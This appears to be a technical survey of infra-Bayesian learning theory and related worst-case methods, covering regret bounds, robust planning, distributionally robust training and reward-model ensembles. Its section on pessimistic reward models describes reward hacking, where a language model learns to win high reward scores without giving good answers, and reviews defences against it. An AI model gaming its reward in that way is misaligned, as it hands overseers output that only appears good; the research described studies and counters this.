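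The program checks every policy, which would quickly become impractical on longer problems. If an agent makes five decisions in a row, each between two actions, and gets one of two possible observations before each decision, it could face 62 different situations. It would therefore have 2^62 deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10^18. More memory or faster hardware would only make slightly longer problems feasible.

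The theory does offer a better approach for some of these problems. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes supra-MDPs, in which each action leads to a credal set over possible next states. They are similar to robust Markov decision processes, which engineers already use. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Gelb gives an algorithm that finds an optimal policy whose choices depend only on the current state and time. Supra-MDPs also let an agent ignore detail. A delivery robot could record only which room it's in and use a range for its chance of getting through the door, since the true chance depends on where in the room it's standing. The robot performs somewhat worse with the range, but its guarantee still applies to the full building.

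The 2026 program doesn't include any of this. Its developers say some of their planned extensions are under way, and the first one they mention is making decisions over several steps under Knightian uncertainty.

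## What infra-Bayesian agents can be proved to learn, and at what cost

The 2026 program comes with no proof that its average regret shrinks as it gains experience. Earlier papers proved this for other infra-Bayesian agents. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) covers agents that face a fresh decision each round, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy 2025) also covers decisions over several steps. These proofs use an easier benchmark than the usual one. They also address only how many rounds an agent needs, not how much computing it must do in each round.

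### Regret against a guaranteed value

In an ordinary bandit, regret is the reward lost by comparison with always pulling the best arm. If nature can pick any member of a credal set, a hypothesis no longer fixes what an arm is worth on average, only the least it can be worth. Infra-Bayesian regret therefore uses the best guaranteed value as its benchmark:

regret after N rounds = N × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (expected total reward when nature does its worst within the hypothesis)

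Suppose arm A pays $1 with a chance that nature can set anywhere between 0.2 and 1 on each pull, and arm B pays $1 with a chance of exactly 0.25. Arm B has the best guaranteed value, 25 cents a round, so an agent that always pulls it has zero regret. That agent earns about $250 in 1,000 rounds. If A would have paid every time, the agent has missed about $750, but this doesn't count as regret. By the same measure, the cautious agent in the trap bandit had almost no regret in safe worlds, although it earned less than half of what it could have.

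The agent needs to learn when it has several hypotheses. If we add a second one, that A pays with a probability of at least 0.9, always pulling B has a regret of $650 under that hypothesis. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis therefore has to learn to pull A. In a world where A always pays, both hypotheses are true, but the second guarantees 90 cents a round. Appel and Kosoy point out that a low-regret agent earns at least about as much as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. It learns which guarantees it can rely on, but it need not exploit a regularity that none of its hypotheses describes.

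This weaker benchmark helps in some problems with several steps per episode, where regret against the best action in hindsight has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, whatever algorithm the agent uses. That bound doesn't apply to regret against the guaranteed value. But when there are few arms and no memory between rounds, the weaker benchmark has no advantage, because standard adversarial bandit algorithms already come close to the guaranteed value or beat it. Kosoy acknowledges this, and her thesis deals with problems that have too many arms for those algorithms.

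### Imprecise bandits

In an imprecise bandit, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. On each round the agent picks an arm, and nature, knowing the arm and the history, can pick any distribution from that arm's set. The agent then sees an outcome, which usually contains more information than the reward.

One of the thesis's examples is a controller for a small city's traffic lights. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each day the controller sets how long every light stays red or green, then observes the traffic. The average traffic on the third road and the average total leaving the district are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can depend on the weather, the films or the lights, so the hypotheses do not specify it.

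Neither stochastic nor adversarial bandit theory fits this problem. Stochastic bandit theory assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. Adversarial bandit theory drops that assumption, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to vary smoothly with the arm. The reward might not do so here, because drivers might abruptly change their habits once a red light exceeds some length.

The thesis gives a formula for total waiting time, which shows that the controller has to learn the average traffic from the district and on the third road, but doesn't have to predict who goes to the beach. Suppose these averages are 0.2 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each light must last at least a minute. The setting with the best guarantee gives district drivers two minutes of red and one of green at both junctions. Because the timing is identical, the total wait is the same however the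 residents split. If average traffic from the district rose to 0.8, every light should last one minute.

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It adapts a standard bandit method that always pulls the arm with the highest plausible reward:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set with the highest guaranteed value, and the arm that achieves it.
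3. Pull that arm repeatedly, averaging the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to shrink the set substantially.
4. Remove every hypothesis that the average contradicts, and return to step 2.

With high probability the true hypothesis stays in the set, so the reward guaranteed under the chosen hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one. If the arm yields that reward, the agent has no regret. If it yields less, the average outcome contradicts the chosen hypothesis and the agent soon drops it. Nature can make a bad arm look good only by giving the agent high rewards for pulling it.

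### The bound and what it leaves out

Kosoy proves that IUCB's regret grows no faster than

R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the number of dimensions in the space of hypotheses. D_W is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis puts on the average outcome, which is two in the traffic example. R is similar to a condition number, and is large when the conditions are scaled very unevenly across arms and hypotheses.

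The average outcomes that a hypothesis allows form a flat slice through the set of all possible ones, and S is the sine of the angle at which the slice meets the edge of that set. When the angle is small, S is close to 0 and learning is slow, because a tiny error in the conditions can greatly change which outcomes look possible. For hypotheses that fix a single conditional probability, S is 1, the most favourable value.

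If total regret grows with √N, the agent needs four times as many rounds to halve its average regret. When a clear enough gap separates the hypotheses that recommend different arms, Kosoy proves a regret bound that grows only with the logarithm of N.

These are good growth rates, but the constants are large. In about the simplest case possible, each arm either wins or loses, and a single unknown number determines every arm's chances. Even in this case, with the settings the thesis suggests, its explicit bound is higher than the largest regret the agent could have until about 160 million rounds. IUCB may do far better than its bound, but the thesis reports no experiments.

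Lower bounds show that every algorithm's regret must depend on some of these parameters. In some problems regret must grow at least in proportion to D_Z√N, and Kosoy constructs others in which a small S or a large R makes learning slow for any agent. It is unknown whether the bound has to include D_W. Kosoy also points out a gap for ordinary linear bandits, a special case of her framework in which the average reward is a linear function of D features of the arm. Her bound for them grows with D², while an existing algorithm has a bound that grows with D.

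The main theorem covers hypotheses that state equations, such as "the total leaving the district averages 0.2", but not inequalities such as "at least 0.2", which an engineer would probably most like to write. As S approaches zero in her construction for S, the hypotheses turn into inequalities, and in D dimensions the regret of any algorithm over N rounds grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 101 dimensions, halving that lower bound on the average regret takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many rounds. Other sets of inequalities can be easier to learn, including those over a short list of arms.

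Kosoy writes that her analysis "ignored computational complexity" and leaves open the question of when IUCB, or any other low-regret algorithm, can run efficiently. Step 2 of IUCB searches for the best combination of hypothesis and arm, judging each by its worst outcome. Step 3 must repeatedly find the remaining hypothesis farthest from a given plane, and maximising a distance over a many-dimensional region is hard in general. An engineer could run IUCB on a coarse grid of hypotheses in two or three dimensions, but the thesis offers no method for hundreds of dimensions.

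### A prediction market over credal sets

Appel and Kosoy split the problem into estimating what nature will do and choosing an action. Their estimator is a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to defensive forecasting and logical induction. The market is much smaller than a logical inductor's because each bettor represents one hypothesis from a finite list.

Suppose one hypothesis is that the chance of rain is always at least 0.8. If the market's price is 0.9, the bettor for this hypothesis makes no bet, because the hypothesis allows 0.9. If the price is 0.5, the bettor bets as though the chance were 0.8, the nearest value the hypothesis allows. Under the paper's rule, the bettor's wealth is then multiplied by 1.32 if it rains and by 0.68 if it doesn't. This bet is fair at the market's odds, but if the hypothesis is true, the bettor gains at least 19% on average.

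The market sets its prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. No bettor can have more than that total, so a bettor with a true hypothesis can't keep profiting, and the market can't keep making forecasts that that hypothesis rules out. The error on each round is the squared Hellinger distance from the market's forecast to the nearest distribution in the true hypothesis's set, and it lies between 0 and 1. With n hypotheses and a failure probability of δ, the errors over all rounds total at most ln(2n/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, that is about 14.5, however long the market runs.

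This bound, like the Bayesian one, grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The market approach can therefore have a useful finite guarantee if it is not required to cover every efficient program.

Credal sets create a problem that ordinary probabilities don't. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the true average is 0.8, and the market's forecast is 0.9 forever. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor never bets against it, but an agent relying on the forecast would overestimate its reward. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, which always bets that rewards will be lower than the market's forecast and profits whenever the forecast is too high.

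### Earning or finding out

A sensible agent chooses actions that either earn nearly as much reward as its hypotheses guarantee or help it tell the hypotheses apart. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilistic hypotheses, measures how well an agent can do this. It is the largest amount by which an agent that randomises between actions in the best possible way could fall short of the reward guaranteed by a hypothesis close to its current estimate. A hypothesis is close if its predictions are within a small distance ε of the estimate, on average over the agent's actions.

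Suppose there are ten arms, and the estimate is that each pays $1 half the time. Under each of ten rival hypotheses, a different arm pays slightly more often. If the agent chooses all the arms equally often, it tests each rival on a tenth of its pulls. A rival is within ε of the estimate only if its favoured arm's advantage is at most about 4.5ε, so the coefficient is about 4.5ε. The agent would lose more money by missing a bigger advantage, but it would also notice it sooner.

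Appel and Kosoy change the definition to suit credal sets. A hypothesis now counts as close to the estimate if the estimated distribution almost belongs to its set, and hypotheses a little too far away count in part instead of dropping out. They prove that after T rounds,

regret ≤ 2T × coefficient(ε) + allowances for excess optimism and for failures of the estimator

where ε is the square root of the estimator's total error bound divided by T. If no other estimate makes the ten-armed problem harder, 1,000 hypotheses give a bound of about 4 cents a round after a million rounds. Unlike the explicit bound for IUCB, that is small enough to be useful.

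Their lower bound is weaker than the one for ordinary hypotheses. The table shows how fast regret grows in three cases, leaving out estimation error.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret grows at most like | Regret of any algorithm grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from this result |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The two bounds don't match, but together they largely settle which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the total estimation error grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, the agent's average regret falls as a negative power of T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

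For the linear problems in the 2024 thesis, with finite lists of actions and outcomes, the new bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square. This closes the gap that Kosoy identified. With 100 dimensions, it cuts the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret by a factor of about 10,000. The new bound doesn't help when there are few dimensions. In the example with a single unknown number, it becomes informative only after roughly 200 million rounds.

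### Decisions over several steps

In a supra-MDP, or the similar robust Markov decision process, each action leads to a credal set. If the agent already knows these sets and the number of steps is fixed, it can find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step:

value(state, steps left) = highest, over actions, of the lowest expected value of [reward + value(next state, steps left − 1)]

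Suppose the delivery robot that records only its room earns 1 for delivering through a door and 0.8 for delivering by a longer route. Each attempt at the door succeeds with a chance between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the robot's exact position. With one step left, the door guarantees an expected reward of only 0.6 and the longer route guarantees 0.8, so the robot takes the longer route. With two steps left, trying the door first guarantees an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the robot tries the door once and takes the longer route if that fails.

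If the robot is in the best position throughout, this plan earns 0.98 on average. A planner that tracked the exact position would try the door twice and earn 0.99, so the robot loses only 0.01 by using the coarse description.

With 10 rooms, 4 actions and 10 steps, this method needs only 400 lowest-expectation calculations. It relies on the probabilities at each step being able to vary independently of those at other steps, and planning can be much harder when they are linked.

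Learning the credal sets from experience is a different problem. Appel and Kosoy treat each whole policy as a single action and each episode as a single round. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, they prove that some algorithm has regret of at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

if the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run. The long run may be very long, because the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. Once both use the same reward scale, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷ × A. For the 10 rooms and 4 actions above, that is 40 million episodes. For 100 states it is 4 × 10^14.

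In the same small building, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound on average regret falls below 1 after about 400,000 episodes, which a simulator could run. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, it takes 4 × 10^13 episodes, far more than any real robot could run.

The computing requirement is a bigger obstacle. Even the small building has 4^100, or about 10^60, deterministic policies that depend on the room and the time. The algorithm has to find the best randomisation over policies in every episode, and Appel and Kosoy say it isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T with a reasonable dependence on S, A and H. One existing polynomial-time method comes close, but it has to observe the opponent's action on every step. A robot can't do that, because it sees only whether the door opened, not which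 chance of success nature chose.

### Matolcsi's review and the replies

David Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, with a technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. In the companion, he concludes that the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak", but that the theory might plausibly bring the field closer to good guarantees.

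Matolcsi accepts the problem that the theory is meant to solve, and illustrates it with a simple policy. One action never incurs a loss and another always does, whatever the agent observes. The agent's hypotheses are all ordinary bandits, in which each observation depends only on the current action and chance. The policy takes the second action as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches to the first forever. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the policy incurs the loss only twice on average, so its regret is tiny, but if they always alternate, it incurs the loss at every step.

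A broader set of hypotheses only changes where the agent can fail. If the agent can also represent worlds with finitely many hidden states, the same flaw can appear when it meets a sequence that marks the square-free numbers, those not divisible by any square above 1. Matolcsi concedes that these policies look contrived, but they show that low regret inside the hypothesis class guarantees nothing outside it.

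An infra-Bayesian learner can exclude this flaw by adding the hypothesis that the free action never incurs a loss and the observations could be anything. Every world in the example satisfies this hypothesis. Under it, the flawed policy's regret grows with every round, because the hypothesis allows the pattern that triggers the flaw. A learner with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't keep incurring losses, whatever pattern it sees.

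Another of Matolcsi's examples is harder to deal with. The agent's actions don't affect what it observes, but the observations spell out a message in Morse code that promises a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking the worse action for a while. The promise is false, and when it fails, a new one replaces it. With a suitable prior, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward keeps complying for a fixed fraction of its life.

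Suppose the better action earns 0.2 a round and each good observation earns 0.5. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that the observations could be anything, and don't depend on the agent's actions, guarantees only 0.2 a round. If half the observations are good, an agent that believes every message earns 0.25 a round, when it could have earned 0.45 by taking the better action. Its regret under this hypothesis doesn't reveal the mistake, because 0.25 is above the guarantee. To rule out the mistake, the designer has to add a hypothesis that about half the observations will be good whatever the agent does. The two-armed example has the same weakness, and none of the later theorems removes it, because they all use the guaranteed value as the benchmark.

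Critics also call the maximin rule paranoid, because an agent that always planned for the worst case might refuse to leave the house for fear of a stroke in the next few seconds. Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and holds an ordinary prior over many hypotheses. If one hypothesis puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and that limit holds, the agent will learn to rely on it. This is a good answer when the list of hypotheses is rich enough, but a richer list takes longer to learn. The 2024 lower bounds suggest that limits of this kind, which are inequalities, can be among the slowest hypotheses to learn in high dimensions.

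The theorems of 2024 and 2025 address much of the complaint that the guarantees were weak. They give explicit rates for problems with infinitely many arms and for robust decision processes, which other researchers were already studying independently. A designer can't use the theorems to choose which hypotheses to include, and they have not yet led to an efficient algorithm for learning over several steps.

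The theorems also leave out traps, which are actions with permanent consequences. Matolcsi's example has two possible worlds. In one, the first action leads to heaven forever and the second to hell, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. No agent can have low regret in both. He doesn't count this against infra-Bayesianism in particular, noting that classical learning theory has no good answer either. The usual reply is that learning is possible when there are no traps, for instance when time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them. Both sets of theorems rely on that condition, so they don't apply to a robot that can break itself or the door.

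## Worst-case methods machine learning already uses

Engineers can already build systems that plan for the worst case without using infra-Bayesianism. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces one line of worst-case planning back to 1973, and developers of language models now use similar ideas in training. They handle much larger problems than the 2026 infra-Bayesian program does, so infra-Bayesianism is useful to practitioners only if it adds something to these methods.

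### Robust planning

A Markov decision process describes a problem by its states, the actions available in each state, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The best policy can depend heavily on those probabilities, which engineers usually estimate from limited data. Iyengar (2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) replaced the single estimate with a set of possible probabilities. In Iyengar's version, each pair of a state and an action has its own set of distributions over the next state, and the planner assumes the worst distribution in each set.

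A planner can't work backwards from the last step, as in the delivery robot example, if the task has no fixed end. It instead discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1 and solves the worst-case Bellman equation:

value(state) = highest, over actions, of the lowest expected value of [reward + γ × value(next state)]

The program starts with any guess at the values, uses the right-hand side to update every state's value, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so if γ is 0.9, 66 sweeps reduce the error by a factor of at least 1,000.

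The only extra work is finding the worst allowed probabilities. Suppose an action has estimated chances of 70%, 20% and 10% of leading to states worth 10, 6 and 0, and up to ten percentage points of probability can move between states. In the worst case, all ten move from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 8.2 to 7.2. A program can find this case by sorting the states by value. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives exact algorithms for sets of allowed probabilities like this one, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem. Planning for the worst case therefore adds little computation wherever ordinary planning is feasible.

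The set can come from data. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) use past observations to build a set that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. The policy with the best worst case over that set then achieves at least its worst-case value with 95% confidence. This ties the set more closely to evidence than a range the designer writes down, but it still assumes that the list of states is adequate.

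### When uncertainty is linked across states

These algorithms work because nature can choose the probabilities for each state independently, a condition called rectangularity. Grand-Clément explains that once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst probabilities is itself a Markov decision process, with nature as the decision-maker. An ordinary agent's action in one state doesn't restrict its actions in another, and if nature has the same freedom, the same algorithms work for nature too.

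Without that freedom, the problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient general method for it exists. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that Wiesemann and his co-authors proved this hardness even for convex sets. Grand-Clément gives a proof that uses a puzzle about round trips.

In one example, a traveller starts at home and moves each day along one of the one-way roads joining 20 towns. Each day at home earns a reward of 1, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day. The traveller makes no decisions; nature sets the probability of taking each road to delay the traveller's returns. The probabilities of entering any one town must add up to one, so nature's choices for different towns are linked. This condition limits the average time between returns to at most 20 days, and nature can make every return take exactly 20 days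 only if some round trip visits each town once. If such a trip exists, the worst-case total reward is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9^20), or about 1.14. Otherwise, it is higher. A program that could calculate the worst case would therefore also determine whether the trip exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Engineers can avoid this difficulty by ignoring the links, but the resulting plans may be too cautious. Suppose a drone makes one delivery to the north and one to the south each day, and a steady wind from an unknown direction always ruins exactly one of them. The drone is certain to complete one delivery a day. A planner that treats the two directions independently assumes the wind could ruin both, so it can't guarantee any deliveries. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies an intermediate case, with a single overall limit on deviations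 instead of the many linked constraints in the known hard cases.

Links also give an agent something to learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past chooses at random every time and guarantees an expected total of about 2.37. An agent that chooses at random once, sees what happens and then sticks to the right action guarantees about 4.29. If nature could swap the actions before each choice, learning wouldn't help, and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37.

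An infra-Bayesian agent can represent this situation with two a-measures over whole histories, one for each arrangement of the actions. The maximin rule then picks the policy that learns. This is an advantage over planners that treat every choice by nature as independent. But infra-Bayesian beliefs can also represent the traveller's problem, so computing their lower expectations is NP-hard in general too.

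### Distributionally robust training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust training minimises the highest average loss over a set of data distributions. *RobustDebias* (2026), which applies the method to bias in language models, notes that designers typically choose the set to include the test distributions where they want the model to do well. In a common version, the data is divided into groups and the set contains every weighted mixture of them, so the highest average loss is the loss on the worst group.

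Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, used this idea to train language models on mathematics problems. Their procedure forms the groups during training:

1. Sort the problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts.
2. Keep a running average of the training loss in each bin.
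3. Give each bin a weight that grows exponentially with its average loss, up to a cap.
4. Multiply the training signal from each problem by its bin's weight.

The exponential weights approximate the worst case smoothly. If two bins have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and the sharpness setting is 5, the second bin gets about 95% of the weight. A higher setting would give the second bin nearly all the weight but make training more sensitive to noise.

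In a second method, they left the weights unchanged and varied the number of attempts the model made at problems in each bin, keeping the average at four per problem. They compared both methods with standard reinforcement learning on models of three sizes. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | Standard training | Weighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
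|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

These gains are useful and require no additional attempts, but the comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, which may overstate every score. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, weighting the bins raised accuracy on the worst group from about 34% to 39.6%. An existing robust method with fixed groups achieved about two thirds of that gain, reaching 37.7%.

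It's less clear that guarding against the worst case caused the gains. Reallocating attempts helped about as much as changing the weights, so both methods may help mainly by putting more effort into problems the model can still learn from. The training loss also differs from the failure rate, because training scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. A problem that the model fails every time therefore produces no reward signal, so the procedure doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on the hardest problems.

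### Pessimistic reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. The language model may then learn to write answers that score well without being good, for instance by making them longer. This is called reward hacking, and a common defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree.

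Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, examine three ways of combining the scores, all from earlier work by Coste and colleagues. One takes the average, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. They derive all three from one worst-case problem. Nature can change the weight on each reward model but pays a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original weights. The resulting score is

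−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score. When β is large, nature can't afford to change the weights much and the result is close to the average. When β is close to zero, the result is close to the lowest score.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. The average is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Worst-case score | Average minus variance ÷ 2β |
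|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The variance rule is a good approximation until β gets small, when it gives a score lower than any of the ten models did.

The worst-case rule has an infra-Bayesian form. Each set of weights on the reward models is a probability distribution, and its penalty is a nonnegative constant, so together they make an a-measure with a scale of 1 and the penalty as its offset. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the complete collection of these a-measures defines an infradistribution. So reward-model ensembles already use a belief more general than a credal set, with a formula that a program can evaluate in one line and without needing the infra-Bayesian update.

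Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they report that Coste and colleagues found less reward hacking with pessimistic rules, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble can share the same faults. If all the models give higher scores to long answers, the lowest score will also be higher for long answers. An ensemble of five separate models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one model, and its estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%. Some developers save computation by sharing most of the network across the ensemble and training only the final layers separately.

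Other recent methods reduce the need for separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates that are implicit in language models trained on preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar answers in systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its proofs cover a deliberately simplified setting that the paper doesn't claim is realistic.

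Developers can also be cautious by keeping a language model close to its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data at three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller reward models as the reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as conservatism increased.

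This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the conservatism setting also changed a penalty in the second stage of training. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training narrowed the range of answers, but the models' entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, was almost the same at all three levels. The experiment used the average score, so it doesn't test the worst-case rules.

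### Credal networks and Cohen's pessimistic agents

A network can also output a credal set directly. Suppose an app identifies mushrooms, and a good meal is worth 1 and a poisoning is worth −10. If an ordinary classifier gives a 92% chance that a mushroom is edible, the expected value of eating it is 0.12. A credal network might instead give a range from 70% to 95%. The lower expectation, at 70%, is −2.3, so a cautious user would not eat the mushroom.

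In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Kaizheng Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers to output a lower and an upper probability for each class, using a loss inspired by distributionally robust training. They reported higher accuracy than ordinary ensembles and better detection of images unlike the training data. The additional outputs take little computation, but an ensemble still multiplies the computation by the number of networks. The true probability can still lie outside even a wide range if the new data differ from the training data in a way the loss wasn't designed to handle.

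Michael Cohen's work on pessimistic agents is probably closest to infra-Bayesianism in spirit. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a Bayesian posterior over models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability passes a threshold, then picks the policy whose worst outcome across those models is best. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Over time, it does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

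Suppose this agent starts the trap bandit with a 1% probability that the world is risky. With a threshold of 95%, it ignores the danger, but with a threshold of 99.8%, it considers the risky worlds and avoids the trap. If a mentor then pulls the dangerous arm 200 times without a catastrophe, the probability of a risky world falls to just over 0.1% and the agent stops considering risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent in the 2026 experiment had no prior for the danger and no such threshold.

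Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore has a way to stop being cautious, and the mentor lets it learn where exploring alone could be fatal. The infra-Bayesian regret theorems don't cover such traps. But the safety proof depends on assumptions about the agent's models, including that one of them describes the true world. Infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid that assumption. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that no one could run at scale.

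### What infra-Bayesianism adds

The table compares these methods with infra-Bayesianism on four points.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty set | After an observation | Dependence on the agent's policy | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planning | Usually a margin around estimated probabilities | The set usually stays the same | Only through the agent's actions | Problems whose states a program can list |
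| Distributionally robust training | Groups of data | Training changes the weights | Not usually modelled | Language models with billions of parameters |
| Reward-model ensembles | Disagreement between trained models | The ensemble usually stays the same | Not usually modelled | Language models |
| Credal networks | Learned from training data | A new set for each input | Not usually modelled | Image classifiers |
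| Cohen and Hutter's agent | The most probable models | Bayes' rule, then a new set | Only through the agent's actions | Theory only |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | Hypotheses that the designer supplies | An update that preserves earlier plans | The set can depend directly on the policy | Small bandits and similar one-step problems |

Infra-Bayesianism has no clear advantage in where its sets come from, because the designer has to supply the hypotheses. It offers more help in learning which set is correct. Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on robust reinforcement learning trains an agent in a simulator and assumes the real world lies within a known distance of it. Their agent starts with several possible sets and learns from the real environment which guarantees hold. That would be valuable when no accurate simulator exists, as with a household robot that has to work around people. So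 far, though, this advantage has been shown only through regret bounds, and there is no efficient algorithm for decisions over several steps.

The infra-Bayesian update rule is more distinctive, because it keeps an agent to the plan it made before an observation. But an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and follows it also keeps to its plan, without updating. Reinforcement learning often works this way, since it scores complete attempts and adjusts a policy that the system then follows. The rule is most likely to matter for systems that replan partway through a task while still planning for the worst case.

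The clearest difference concerns environments that respond to the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which describes the 2026 program, cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn the value of each action. In such environments, these agents can converge only to policies that remain best given the environment's response to them. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, this excludes one-boxing, which an infra-Bayesian agent can choose because it compares whole policies.

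Aryal and colleagues compared the program only with Bayesian agents and standard decision theories, so none of the experiments shows that these differences from existing worst-case methods matter. In the bandit that gave only ranges, an ordinary robust planner would also have pulled the second arm every time. In the trap bandit, a planner that took the worst case over safe and risky worlds would also have avoided the trap once it had identified the arm. In Newcomb's problem, the agent had no Knightian uncertainty, so its worst-case rule had no effect.

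## Whether trained networks reason as either theory describes

A frequent objection to both theories is that deep learning doesn't work the way either of them describes. Engineers train language models without building in any traders or credal sets. One of the theories could still describe the result, but people who suggest this may be claiming any of three things:

- Gradient descent behaves like an ideal reasoner, with the training data as its evidence and the possible settings of the weights as its hypotheses.
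- The trained network reasons this way about its input. Its weights stay fixed, and it treats the text so far as evidence about what comes next.
- The network's answers satisfy some of the theory's conditions, whatever produces them. For example, its probabilities for a claim and the claim's negation might add up to one.

Researchers have much more evidence about trained networks than about training itself. Most of it concerns ordinary Bayesian reasoning or Solomonoff induction, not logical induction or infra-Bayesianism.

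### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is when a trained network gets better at a task by using examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists five English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate a sixth word correctly.

This learning can be expected to look Bayesian because minimising log loss favours the forecasts a Bayesian would make with a prior that matches the training data. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. In this data, 34% of sequences begin with two heads and 26% with three, so a third head follows the first two about 76% of the time. A network that minimises its average log loss must therefore forecast 76% after two heads. A Bayesian who gives the two coins equal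 prior weight makes the same forecast, because two heads favour the first coin by 16 to 1, and 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 is also about 0.76.

The same holds for any mixture of tasks, with each task's prior equal to its share of the training data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind that mainly covers their own work, sets out the general result, which requires that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. The result doesn't show how the network computes its forecasts, and on short sequences a lookup table of frequencies would predict just as well.

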